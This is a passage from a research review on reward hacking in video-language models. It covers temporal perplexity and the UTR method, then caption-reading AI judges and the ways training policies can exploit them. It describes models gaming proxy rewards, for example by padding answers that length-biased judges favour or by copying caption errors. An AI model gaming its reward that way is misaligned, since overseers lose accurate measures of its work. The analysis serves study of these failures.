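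In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward. Yu and colleagues map caption training onto this scheme. At step t, the state is $V_{1:t}$, the frames up to that point. The action is the next piece of text, $x_t$, and the reward R measures how well the text fits the frames. They measure this fit with cross-entropy, the supervised loss. Because a lower loss is better, the reward has to be the loss with its sign reversed. The ideal objective is then

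$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t R(V_{1:t}, x_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. It describes a commentary that keeps pace with the film, so that each new piece of text depends on everything shown so far.

Real captions are different. Neighbouring frames look alike and annotation is expensive, so annotators write texts that a few frames can support. If $V_{k:t}$ is a set of frames that is enough for $x_t$, training in practice maximises the same sum with the reward for $V_{k:t}$ in place of the reward for $V_{1:t}$. The difference between the two sums is the reward gap:

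$$\Delta R = \sum_{t=1,\,1\le k\le t}^{T}\gamma^t\big(R(V_{1:t},x_t) - R(V_{k:t},x_t)\big)$$

The set of frames begins at k, so a larger k leaves fewer frames. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as t grows and as fewer frames are enough for the description. They take this to explain why models do worse on longer videos.

The conclusion about length follows mostly from adding more terms. If each step contributes a gap of 0.05 with no discount, the total is 0.5 after ten steps and 5 after a hundred. The text at each step still depends on the earlier frames just as much, so performance per question need not fall just because the total is larger.

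The conclusion about fewer frames is harder to accept. If a few frames are enough to predict the text, the reward from those frames is about the same as the reward from the whole video, so the gap is smallest, close to zero, where the shortcut is easiest. ΔR also compares only the proxy reward for the same caption under two inputs. It doesn't include true performance, which the paper's own definition of reward hacking requires.

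The decision process also describes the models only loosely. As Yu and colleagues note, a video-language model receives all the sampled frames before it produces its first word. They use the same index t for frames and pieces of text, though a clip of 32 frames may have a caption of 10 tokens or 200. In supervised tuning, the model's output never affects later steps, because the reference text supplies every earlier word.

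### Temporal perplexity

To turn the idea into a measurement, Yu and colleagues take the extreme case in which the subset is one frame. They call the result temporal perplexity, or TPL:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{tpl}} = -\big(R_{\text{ppl}}(V_{1:T},x_T) - R_{\text{ppl}}(V_{T:T},x_T)\big)$$

Here $R_{\text{ppl}}$ is the mean negative log-likelihood of the text's tokens, which is the ordinary supervised loss. TPL is therefore the loss with one frame minus the loss with all frames. "Perplexity" normally means the exponential of that loss, so TPL is a difference in log perplexity.

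In one hypothetical clip, a cook cracks eggs, whisks them and pours them into a pan, and the caption lists each step. In another, a man sits reading on a bench, and the caption describes only that.

| Invented clip | Loss from all frames | Loss from one frame | TPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook making an omelette | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Man reading on a bench | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

The scores are averages per token, so the difference adds up over a whole caption. If each caption has 20 tokens, the full video makes the omelette caption about nine million times as probable as a single frame does ($e^{16}$). For the caption about the man on the bench, the factor is only 2.7. A model that uses only one frame scores almost as well on the bench clip as one that uses them all, so training on that clip provides hardly any incentive to use the other frames.

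This reading makes sense without the derivation, but the two are inconsistent. If reward is the negative of the loss, ΔR for a single frame equals TPL, which is 0.80 for the cook and 0.05 for the man on the bench. But Yu and colleagues write that a lower TPL indicates a larger ΔR and therefore worse hacking. That relation holds only if R in the gap formula is the loss itself, in which case a model maximising its reward would be maximising its errors. It is safer to interpret a low TPL as the mark of a text that gives a model little reward for using more than one frame.

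TPL also depends on which frame is used. The formula specifies the last frame, but the accompanying text describes a randomly sampled keyframe. In the earlier example of the dog and the tower of blocks, the caption could be predicted well from the last frame, which shows the dog among the fallen blocks, but not from a frame of the girl stacking them. The same clip could therefore receive a low or a high TPL.

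TPL also depends on the model that computes the losses. Yu and colleagues used their own video model, trained on the full set of video data, so that the texts would be similar to those it had seen in training. If that model has learned to ignore most frames, its loss will be similar with one frame and with all of them, even for a caption that needs the whole clip. TPL would then be low because of the model rather than the caption.

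A low score can have other causes. If a caption belongs to the wrong video, no number of frames will help to predict it. If the caption can be guessed from the question and general knowledge, no frame is necessary. A third loss, computed without any frames, would identify these guessable captions, but the paper doesn't report one. A high TPL also doesn't show that frame order matters. A caption that lists a dog, a car and a church, each visible in a different frame, needs several frames but would fit them equally well in any order.

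### Does training on high-TPL texts help?

To test TPL, Yu and colleagues used it to sort data from VideoChat2, the collection of video conversations also used in the Tarsier ablation. They fine-tuned models on subsets with different TPL ranges, then on mixtures of those subsets. Models trained on data with a higher average TPL scored better on several benchmarks. Yu and colleagues describe the correlation as significant but give no coefficient. Adding more data did not help when TPL was low.

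The last result is central to the paper's account of the anti-scaling law, but the paper describes it in two ways. According to the introduction, adding data makes temporal performance worse because weak examples dilute good ones, but the analysis of the same experiment reports only that performance does not improve. A plateau is a weaker result than inverse scaling in training data, and one would expect it from examples that teach little.

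Sorting by TPL can also change the subject matter of the data. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over each dataset in VideoChat2 and found relatively high values for YouCook2, a set of cooking videos, and TextVR, a set that involves reading text in videos. A high-TPL subset may therefore contain more cooking and on-screen writing than a low-TPL one, which could explain part of the difference in results. TextVR also shows how the score can mislead. A caption that repeats the words on a shop sign is hard to predict from a random frame without the sign, but a single frame with the sign would be enough.

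The second line of evidence comes from attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each input token as it produces an answer. Yu and colleagues averaged the attention weights over the tokens of each frame and reported that models trained on data with higher TPL spread their attention over more frames. In one example, the question is what happened in the video and where a blueberry ended up. The model trained on low-TPL data answers that a person moved the berries from one bowl to another. The model trained on high-TPL data adds that the berry then went onto a plate and finally into a white bowl. Yu and colleagues treat this second answer as more accurate.

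The example varies more than the level of TPL. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two answers appear word for word as those of LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-UTR, the model that Yu and colleagues trained with their full method. Any difference between those models could explain the difference in attention. The better answer is also longer and mentions more events, so its tokens have more frames to draw on. A frame may receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer, so a more direct test would be to remove or replace the frame and check whether the answer changes.

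Human ratings are the best support for TPL. Yu and colleagues randomly selected 100 video-text pairs from VideoChat2 and sorted them into three groups by score. Several annotators then rated each pair from 1 to 3, following written guidelines that covered richness and relevance. Richness meant how much detail and motion the pair contained and how far separate frames had their own descriptions. Relevance meant how well the text matched the video and its changes.

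| TPL group | Richness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| Medium | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Low | 1.61 | 1.64 |

Annotators rated the low-TPL group lower than the high-TPL group on both relevance and richness, so TPL appears to be useful for finding good training pairs. But relevance falls almost as much as richness. Many low-TPL texts may just fit their videos badly, and removing them would help a model even if it had never learned to ignore frames. The annotators did not judge whether one frame would have been enough, which is what TPL is supposed to measure. Their ratings support TPL more as a general quality filter than as a measure of hacking.

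### Texts that need every frame

Yu and colleagues derive two principles for better training texts. The first is high frame information density, which means that the text should correspond uniquely to as many frames as possible. The second is high inter-frame information dynamics, which means that descriptions of different frames should fit together and show how events progress.

A dataset can meet one principle and fail the other. COSA, an earlier method, makes artificial videos by joining unrelated image-caption pairs, so each frame has its own text but nothing connects one frame to the next. An ordinary summary describes a connected event but may leave most frames without any text of their own.

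The proposed method, Unhackable Temporal Rewarding or UTR, tries to meet both by producing text from the paths of people and objects. Software first samples 16, 24 or 32 frames from a video. A detector called GRiT finds the subjects in each frame and records their location, appearance and action:

$$X_t = \{x_t^{\text{loc}}, x_t^{\text{app}}, x_t^{\text{act}}\} = F(v_t)$$

A tracking program called ByteTrack then links the detections across frames, giving each subject an identity and a trajectory. If a dataset already has suitable annotations, the pipeline can use those instead. It discards low-confidence detections, short or broken trajectories, and objects that take up less than 1/32 of the image.

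The last step turns the trajectories into questions and answers. The pipeline picks subjects and frames at random and gives the model some of their attributes, such as a box around an object in one frame. The model has to predict the full record of those subjects across the video:

$$P(Y \mid V, Y_q)$$

where Y is the complete set of trajectories, V the video and $Y_q$ the part included in the query. Yu and colleagues call this bidirectional querying, because a location can serve as the cue for a description or the other way round, and the cue can come from the beginning, middle or end.

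In the clip of the tower, which has 16 sampled frames and a dog that enters at frame 9, a model might be given a box in frame 12 and asked what is inside it and where that object goes. The correct answer would identify a running dog and give its box in each frame from 9 to 16. A model that uses only the last frame could identify the dog and place one box correctly, but it would have to guess the other seven. Each box has four coordinates, so the trajectory contains 32 numbers, which could easily outweigh a short caption in a loss averaged over tokens.

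This makes the original shortcut harder to use but does not remove all shortcuts. An object that stands still has the same box in every frame, so a model could copy its whole trajectory from one frame. None of the filters listed in the paper removes such objects, and checking that boxes overlap between frames may even favour slow ones. If an object moves smoothly, a model could fill in much of its path from a few points. The generated answers can also include an ordinary summary, as in the *Zootopia* example, and that part is still as easy to predict from the final frames as before. The name "Unhackable" is therefore not a guarantee, and by the result of Skalse and colleagues, almost no reward would be unhackable in the technical sense.

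The detector's mistakes also carry over into the texts. Yu and colleagues had people rate 100 generated samples from 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.98 for box location, 2.57 for trajectory consistency and 2.23 for the descriptions. A model can lower its loss by reproducing a wrong description, which would again raise the proxy reward without improving the model's output about the video. Yu and colleagues list this dependence on the detector and tracker as the method's main limitation.

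### Reading the ablations

Video-UTR joins the SigLIP image encoder to the language model Qwen2-7B. A preliminary stage trains only the projector. The main stage uses trajectory data from the video collections HowTo100M, MeViS and LaMOT, together with VideoChat2 conversations and 790,000 image-text examples. Yu and colleagues then tested versions with parts of the method removed. For the trajectory data, they trained one version without it and another that replaced it with a similar volume of VideoChat2 data.

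| Version | Training examples | MVBench | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Video-UTR | 1.1 million | 58.78 | 56.44 | 55.00 |
| Without bidirectional querying | 1.0 million | 58.45 | 56.11 | 54.21 |
| Without trajectory data | 780,000 | 54.63 | 54.74 | 54.15 |
| VideoChat2 instead of trajectory data | 1.1 million | 57.65 | 53.39 | 53.65 |

On MVBench, the trajectory data add 4.15 points, while the same volume of ordinary video data from VideoChat2 adds 3.02, nearly three quarters as much. According to the text, the extra VideoChat2 data brought no further gains, but the paper's table shows a gain on MVBench. Most of the improvement there may come from having more video data of almost any kind. The VideoChat2 data may also suit MVBench particularly well, because the same researchers introduced both in the same paper.

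The other two benchmarks are better evidence for UTR. VideoChat2 data lower the score by 1.35 points on TGIF-QA and 0.50 on ActivityNet-QA, whereas the trajectory data raise it by 1.70 and 0.85. The two sets are equal in size, so the difference has to come from their content. Short answers probably explained a similar pattern in Tarsier but are a less likely cause here, because the ActivityNet-QA prompt asks for a single word or phrase. Still, the gaps are only one to three points, and the paper gives no measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

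Random querying, which Yu and colleagues say forces the model to observe the whole video, seems to contribute little. Removing it lowers scores by 0.33 points on MVBench and TGIF-QA and by 0.79 on ActivityNet-QA. Even these drops could be due to missing training data rather than the lack of querying. The MVBench score without querying, 58.45, is identical to the score for a model with 180,000 trajectory examples instead of 325,000, and adding 180,000 to the base of 780,000 gives roughly the 1.0 million examples in the table, so both entries may describe the same model.

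MVBench is also a poor measure of whether a model has become better at using temporal information. *Lost in Time* (2024) introduced a rival benchmark, TVBench, after finding that many existing questions don't depend on the order of events. With one image from each video, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 21.2 per cent above chance on MVBench, against 3.0 per cent on TVBench. With the frames shuffled, Tarsier-34B still scored 33.9 per cent above chance on MVBench, but only 4.7 per cent on TVBench. A gain of four points on MVBench could therefore come from better recognition of objects in single frames, and training on boxes and descriptions might well improve that recognition.

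Yu and colleagues also varied the quantity of trajectory data and the number of frames:

| Setting | MVBench | TempCompass | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trajectory examples | 54.63 | 58.88 | 53.37 |
| 180,000 trajectory examples | 58.45 | 58.47 | 52.30 |
| 325,000 trajectory examples | 58.78 | 59.67 | 52.63 |
| 8 frames | 50.93 | 56.28 | 52.56 |
| 24 frames | 50.08 | 56.14 | 52.81 |
| 32 frames | 51.40 | 56.11 | 52.07 |

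The paper concludes from the first three rows that more data gives better performance. This is true for MVBench, though the first 180,000 examples account for 3.82 of the 4.15 points gained. The score on TempCompass, a benchmark of temporal perception, dips and then ends 0.79 points higher. Video-MME falls from 53.37 to 52.63. The drop is small and could be noise, but the model trained without any trajectory data has the best score on that benchmark.

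The UTR-trained model's results hardly change between 8 and 32 frames. Yu and colleagues present this as a success because extra frames do no harm. But a model that has learned to use every frame should usually do better with more of them, unless eight already contain the answer. In the frame tests described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about three points on short Video-MME clips between 16 and 32 frames. The paper includes no matching curve for a model trained without UTR, so the flat curve can't show that UTR changed how the model responds to frames. The MVBench scores in this test are also about seven points lower than in the others, even with 32 frames, and the paper does not explain why.

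The comparison with other models needs similar care. Video-UTR scores 52.6 on Video-MME, against the 33.7 listed for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, whose architecture it follows. UTR cannot be the reason for this gain, because Yu and colleagues' own version without trajectory data scored 53.37. They also report first place on four of seven benchmarks, but Video-UTR has the highest accuracy on only two, MVBench and TempCompass. The count reaches four only if it includes GPT-3.5's ratings of answers on two other benchmarks, and one of those is a tie. PLLaVA, their leading example of a model that suffers from scaling, has higher accuracy than Video-UTR on all four open question-answering tests, including 77.5 to 56.4 on TGIF-QA. These figures come from different papers, so the exact margins mean little.

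The evidence for UTR is stronger on MMBench-Video, a test with longer videos. Video-UTR scored 1.35, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ahead of the 34-billion-parameter versions of PLLaVA (1.16) and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (1.13). On MM-ID, which tests whether a model can follow identities across images, it located objects better than GPT-4V, with 0.328 against 0.244, though QwenVL-Chat reached 0.504. Locating objects is close to what Video-UTR practised on the trajectory data, but it had no MM-ID training data. UTR may therefore improve tracking and locating in particular, even if its effect on general video understanding is small.

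Yu and colleagues show two Video-MME questions where their method does not help. One requires outside knowledge, and the other can be answered from one or a few frames. Their conference poster, *Unhackable Temporal Hacking for Scalable Video MLLMs*, links the first failure to the need for a better language model. If many Video-MME questions are like these, they might explain why the score on that benchmark did not rise, but Yu and colleagues give only these two representative examples and no count.

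### Reward hacking or shortcut learning

Yu and colleagues trained Video-UTR using only supervised learning, without preference pairs or a learned reward model. They list DPO, GRPO and a more explicit temporal reward as future work, so the "reward" in the method's name is more an analogy than a description of the training.

Temporal hacking is arguably just shortcut learning under another name. A shortcut is any way of getting the rewarded output without the evidence the task was meant to require, and researchers can describe one without referring to states, actions or discounts. Yu and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" before introducing "temporal hacking". The advice to train on texts that need more than one frame would be the same under either name.

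The strict definition of reward hacking also fits only part of the problem, because ignoring frames cannot by itself earn more proxy reward than following the whole video. Extra frames never worsen the best possible prediction of a text, because a predictor can ignore them. A one-frame model can therefore at most match a model that uses the whole video perfectly. It earns more reward only if following the whole video is hard to learn, as in the tower example, where the policy that did so sometimes lost track.

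Leaving out detail is a different problem, because the loss directly favours it. A model that describes everything in a clip assigns less probability to a short caption than a model that has learned to write short captions. Yu and colleagues treat thin descriptions and unused frames as one problem, but a model could make full use of all 32 frames and still write "a man in a room", because its training rewards such text.

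Their analogy is still somewhat useful. It helps researchers look for the least demanding policy that could produce the training text, a practical check for any dataset. It also suggests a test to distinguish reward hacking from ordinary poor learning. If the caption loss kept improving during training while scores on questions about the whole video fell, the result would match the curves that Gao and colleagues found for text. The paper doesn't report such a curve.

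The theory explains only part of the anti-scaling law. Its derivation includes the length of the video but not the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. Dilution with weak examples could plausibly explain why more data might not help, but this would be an effect of the data's quality rather than its amount. The theory does not predict that a larger model should hack more, so it cannot explain why PLLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version did worse in its original test. On the project page, Yu and colleagues describe Video-UTR as a family of models but list only one, with 7 billion parameters, so they never tested whether UTR changes the effect of model size.

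### Evidence from other researchers

No one appears to have independently replicated the TPL experiments, but other groups have developed their own filters. The closest is in *ReFoCUS* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to choose frames. The paper gave a reference model 16 different subsets of frames for each video question and measured how much the model's margin in favour of the right answer varied. It kept only questions with a variance above 0.2, which reduced 962,000 question-answer pairs to about 393,000. A low variance means the choice of frames hardly matters, either because any frame will do or because the answer is predictable from biases in the dataset. This supports the view that much video training data gives models little reason to look at particular frames. But the threshold was chosen by inspecting the distribution, so the proportion removed does not estimate how much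 data is hackable.

*TEMPLE* (2025), which constructs preference pairs for DPO, makes a similar argument that relatively static videos are easy to process and teach little about time. Its filter counts scenes and removes videos with many cuts but little new visual content. Because the filter ignores captions, it would keep a lively clip captioned "a man in a room", which TPL might reject.

Results from models trained on still images challenge the theory more directly. A captioned image is the extreme case of temporal hacking, because the whole input is one frame and the TPL is exactly zero. If such captions taught only the use of single frames, a model trained on nothing else should fail when frame order matters. *How Important are Videos for Training Video LLMs?* (2025) tested two versions of LongVU, one built on Llama 3.2 and one on Qwen2, after training on text and images only. Both scored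 significantly above chance on TVBench, and shuffling the frames lowered their scores. They had learned some simple temporal reasoning without any video, perhaps from text. Texts with a low TPL may therefore fail to teach a model to use time, but they do not necessarily destroy an ability that the language model already has.

*Time Blindness* (2025) attributes the problem to the models' architecture, which it concludes cannot extract purely temporal information. Its test videos contain patterns that are visible only over time. People identified more than 95 per cent of them at 20 to 30 frames per second and none at one frame per second, while the video models showed no sensitivity to the frame rate. Training on up to 1,100 such videos, for 30 passes, left the models' accuracy at zero. Failure to learn from 1,100 very artificial clips does not prove that a model cannot learn, and ordinary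 footage has far more content in each frame. But the experiment identifies a weakness that better captions might not fix. This weakness would also distort TPL, because a model that cannot detect the pattern has the same loss from one frame as from all of them. A text that needs every frame would therefore look like one that needs only one.

A large audit of benchmarks suggests that comparing a single frame with the full video may be the wrong contrast to focus on. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks with progressively more information. Among 78 benchmarks with complete results that text-based shortcuts had not already solved, a single frame came within 5 points of full-video accuracy on only 8. One frame beat text alone by a median of 3.3 points. Captions written separately for 32 frames, without the question, came within 5 points of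 full-video accuracy on 23 benchmarks.

Frame order mattered much less than the number of frames. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues tested both order and coverage, models kept a median of 96 per cent of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, but 78 per cent when they received only a continuous tenth of the video. These benchmarks use test questions rather than training captions, so the proportions may not carry over. If they do, many texts with a high TPL would reward a model for collecting facts from several frames but not for learning which came first. Shuffling the frames and measuring the change in loss would detect this, and *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) uses a related test on models trained with reinforcement learning.

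## Judges that read a caption instead of watching the video

Captions can also determine which answers a model is rewarded for. Judging which of two answers about a video is better requires checking both against the footage. Paying people to do this is expensive, and in 2023 and 2024 few models could do it well. Some researchers therefore gave an AI judge a written description of the image or video, either alongside the visual input or in place of it. Any omission or error in the description carries over into the proxy reward.

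### Captions as a remedy for reward hacking

An early version of the idea was meant to prevent reward hacking in a still-image model. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using 10,000 human comparisons collected for $3,000. Annotators were told to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) and to consider helpfulness only if the answers tied. The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, which often made mistakes about images, so the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations in the policy's answers.

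Their method, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model written facts along with the image, such as five captions. If the policy describes a dog that none of the captions mentions, the reward model has a better chance of noticing. Sun and colleagues also added a penalty for contradicting a known answer and another for length, because RLHF made answers longer and the extra text tended to contain more hallucinations. They compared several versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy:

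| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF with the larger reward model raised GPT-4's ratings of general answer quality on LLaVA-Bench by 7.1 points. However, it did not improve the score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and it lowered accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, by 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The pattern fits reward hacking, though the table doesn't include answer lengths or reward scores.

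The captions may not account for all of the improvement from 1.8 to 2.1. Fact-RLHF combines them with the two penalties, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, so the length penalty alone might have raised the score.

### LLaVA-Hound-DPO

In Fact-RLHF, the reward model still received the image. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, removed visual input from the judge altogether. They describe their model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, as the first successful use of DPO for video-language models. Newer models have long overtaken it, but its pipeline is a clear example of a caption standing in for a video:

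1. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote a detailed caption for each of 900,000 videos from ten evenly spaced frames.
2. ChatGPT turned 80,000 of these captions into 240,000 questions with reference answers, which the researchers used for supervised tuning.
3. The tuned model received the videos for 20,000 of the questions and wrote six answers to each, 120,000 in all.
4. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. It had the question, the reference answer and the caption, but no frames.
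5. For each question, the researchers randomly picked one answer that scored at least 3 as the preferred response and one that scored below 3 as the rejected response. They dropped questions whose answers all fell on the same side, which left about 17,000 pairs for DPO.

The scoring cost less than $20. GPT-4V, which could have judged the frames directly, cost 20 times as much per token.

To check the cheaper, caption-reading judge, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4V the frames from 490 videos and had it score answers about them. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.47, so a straight-line fit would account for only about 22 per cent of the variation in either set. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the same answer more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

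Even this moderate agreement may overstate ChatGPT's reliability as a judge. Each test pair had one answer that ChatGPT had preferred and one it had rejected, so the test left out pairs that ChatGPT found hard to separate. GPT-4V had also written the captions. If it misread a frame when writing the caption, it could easily make the same mistake as a judge, and both judges would prefer the same false answer. Human ratings of the same answers would have been a better check.

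### What the caption leaves out

In the earlier invented clip, a girl builds a tower of blocks and a small dog knocks it down. Suppose that the girl laughs briefly between two of the ten sampled frames, and that GPT-4V mistakes the dog for a cat. Its caption reads: "A girl stacks blocks into a tower, and a cat runs in and knocks it over." From this, ChatGPT generates the question "What happens to the tower?" and the reference answer "A cat knocks it over." A judge with only these texts might give the following scores:

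| Answer | Correct? | Match with the caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat knocks it over. | No | Full match | 5 |
| A dog knocks it over. | Yes | Contradicts it | 2 |
| An animal knocks it over and the girl laughs. | Yes | Laugh is missing | 2 |

The false answer becomes the preferred response and is paired with one of the true ones. If it is paired with the answer about the dog, DPO makes the model more likely to report a cat. If it is paired with the answer about the laugh, DPO makes the model less likely to mention a true detail that the caption left out. The judge followed its instructions, and a more capable language model with the same caption would probably make the same choice.

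Random caption errors do less harm than systematic ones. If GPT-4V confused dogs and cats at random, the policy could not predict when to repeat the mistake, and the errors would mainly weaken the training signal. But if GPT-4V regularly mistook small dogs for cats, the policy would earn a higher reward by learning to do the same. LLaVA-Hound could start learning such errors before preference optimisation because its pretraining data included all 900,000 GPT-4V captions. GPT-4V also regularly misses brief events that fall between its ten frames, so the judge will often treat a correct mention of one as a hallucination.

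### Gains under the same kind of judge

DPO raised LLaVA-Hound's average accuracy on three public question-answering benchmarks from 62.65 to 70.75 per cent. ChatGPT graded these answers too, but it compared them with short reference answers that did not come from GPT-4V captions. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the grading with three versions of ChatGPT, the DPO model's accuracy ranged from 70.8 to 82.0 per cent, while its lead over the supervised model stayed between 7.2 and 9.9 points. The improvement is therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure.

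Zhang and colleagues also built their own benchmark, which is less independent. Its questions and reference answers come from detailed captions, and its judge is the same version of ChatGPT that labelled the training pairs. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 3, the threshold that separated preferred from rejected answers in training. The benchmark therefore comes close to measuring the proxy reward on new videos.

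On the benchmark's questions about MSVD videos, DPO raised accuracy from 66.99 to 73.64 per cent, but raised the average score only from 3.09 to 3.12. Scores are whole numbers, so if no answer had lost points, the average would have risen by at least 0.066. Some answers must therefore have scored lower than before. This may be because the preference pairs treated a preferred answer with a score of 3 the same as one with a 5, so training gave the model a reason to reach the threshold but little reason to go beyond it.

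Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had taken a different approach with a model called VLM-RLAIF. Their judge is a supervised video model that receives a detailed description as extra context for the video. Its choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then tunes the policy. The ordinary benchmarks and the caption-judged ones rank this model very differently:

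| Model | MSRVTT, ordinary | MSRVTT, caption judge | TGIF, ordinary | TGIF, caption judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RLAIF | 69.2 | 41.4 | 62.3 | 46.5 |
| LLaVA-Hound, supervised | 58.7 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 70.2 | 68.3 | 61.4 | 74.0 |

VLM-RLAIF scores about the same as LLaVA-Hound-DPO and well above the supervised LLaVA-Hound on the ordinary tests, but far below both on the caption-judged tests, which draw on the same video collections. Its ordinary MSRVTT score comes from a later rerun, but the 63.0 first published would also put it ahead of the supervised LLaVA-Hound.

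The questions differ between the two kinds of test, so the judge is not the only possible cause. LLaVA-Hound was trained on questions and answers that ChatGPT generated from GPT-4V captions, and it had much of its lead before any preference tuning. That training probably helped it produce the kind of answer the caption judge scores highly. Caption-judged scores are therefore a poor way to compare models with different training, even if they can still track one model's progress.

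### A model that judges its own answers

The VLM-RLAIF group later had a video model generate its own preference data in *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as i-SRT. They started from LLaVA-Hound's supervised model and preference data, then trained for nine rounds on the same 17,000 videos and questions. In each round, the model writes two answers and revises its previous round's description of the video. It then picks the better answer using the video and the revised description, and DPO trains it on its choices. The self-rewarding baseline does the same without the description.

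Ahn and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the baseline. A model judging its own answers tends to rely on what sounds plausible rather than on the video, and it favours longer answers. Because the next round trains on these choices, the bias can build up. In one example, the answer to why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick grows from 21 words in the first round to 107 in the ninth, with added claims about convenience and practicality. Ahn and colleagues call this "verbosity hallucination".

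The same example also shows why length bias is hard to remove. The correct answer is on-screen text stating that lip gloss is easier to touch up, which the long answer quotes and the short one misses. A judge that prefers the long answer may be rewarding padding, the correct detail, or both, so a blanket penalty on length could remove useful information along with the padding.

Adding the description kept the chosen answers shorter and made the judge agree with people more often. On 100 questions, with 15 annotators each, the self-rewarding judge agreed with people 59 per cent of the time and the ISR-DPO judge 75 per cent. With only 100 questions, 59 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

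Even so, training with the weaker judge achieved about four fifths of the gain. Averaged over seven caption-judged benchmarks, accuracy rose from 70.2 per cent to 75.6 without descriptions and 77.0 with them. Perhaps a judge that is right only slightly more often than wrong is still useful over thousands of pairs. Or perhaps the self-rewarding judge and the ChatGPT judge in the test both favour longer answers, in which case part of the gain is not real. In a direct comparison using reference answers, GPT-4 preferred ISR-DPO's answers to the longer self-rewarding ones on every benchmark, so length alone did not decide that comparison.

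A description written by the model can also be wrong. For one video, the model described Betta fish in the first round and goldfish in the fifth. A judge relying on the first description could have rejected a correct answer about goldfish. Since the same model writes the description, the answers and the verdict, it can confirm its own mistakes. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, revising the old description worked best, while writing a new one from scratch each round did worse than having none on two of the seven benchmarks.

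### Inaccuracy and exploitation

A judge can make errors that a policy never exploits. To demonstrate exploitation, researchers would need to show that training raises the judge's score while people who watch the videos find the answers no better, or worse. They would also need to identify how the policy earned the extra score, such as by writing longer answers or copying the caption writer's habits.

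LLaVA-RLHF comes closest to this standard, but it uses still images. Its quality rating rose while its hallucination score stayed flat, and its developers observed that its answers grew longer, which could explain the difference. Answers also grew longer over the rounds in the self-rewarding video baseline, but measured accuracy went up, so the evidence of exploitation is weaker.

For LLaVA-Hound-DPO, the evidence shows only that the judge is inaccurate. The dog and cat example shows how a model could exploit the judge, but nobody has shown that the trained model did so. Accuracy under the caption judge peaked after about 350 of some 420 training steps. The later decline looks more like ordinary overfitting than the similar over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found in text models, because they measured the decline against a separate gold standard, whereas the measure that fell here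 is very close to the proxy score itself.

### Current judges

Newer judges usually receive the frames, but they still make many mistakes. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 of them on 1,563 pairs of answers about videos, where guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 63.6 per cent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 63.2. LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained to evaluate answers, reached 63.0. The preferred answers average 102.9 words and the rejected ones 104.6, so a judge can gain little by favouring long answers.

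These figures probably understate how often the judges would be right on ordinary training pairs. To keep the questions hard, the benchmark excludes, for most categories, those that a strong model could answer without the video and those that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small video model, answered correctly. On short perception questions, where the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect option, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9 per cent, and most open models scored below 50. Judges that misread the same scenes as the small model would tend to pick the wrong option, which could explain why some do worse than chance.

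Results from 2026 are similar. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,100 pairs of long answers. The answers average more than 1,100 words, and the two in each pair differ in length by no more than 25 per cent. GPT-5.2 picked the correct answer in 62.9 per cent of pairs. VideoDRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model the team trained for the task, scored 63.8 per cent. Newer models may well judge better.

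VideoDRM's narrow lead over GPT-5.2 is partly due to the scoring rules. GPT-5.2 compares two answers side by side, and such judges often favour whichever comes first or second. To reduce this bias, Wei and colleagues had each side-by-side judge make eight decisions per pair with the order shuffled. They counted the pair as correct only if the right answer won more than half, so a 4–4 tie counts as an error. A judge that guessed at random would score about 36 per cent under this rule, but Wei and colleagues give the random baseline as 50 per cent. VideoDRM scores each answer separately, so position cannot affect it and ties are rare.

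Larger judges are usually better, but not reliably so. This table compares the smaller and larger versions in five model families on VideoRewardBench:

| Judge | Parameters | Overall accuracy (%) | Short perception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 7B → 72B | 48.6 → 58.9 | 32.4 → 41.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 7B → 72B | 57.1 → 63.0 | 46.5 → 43.8 |
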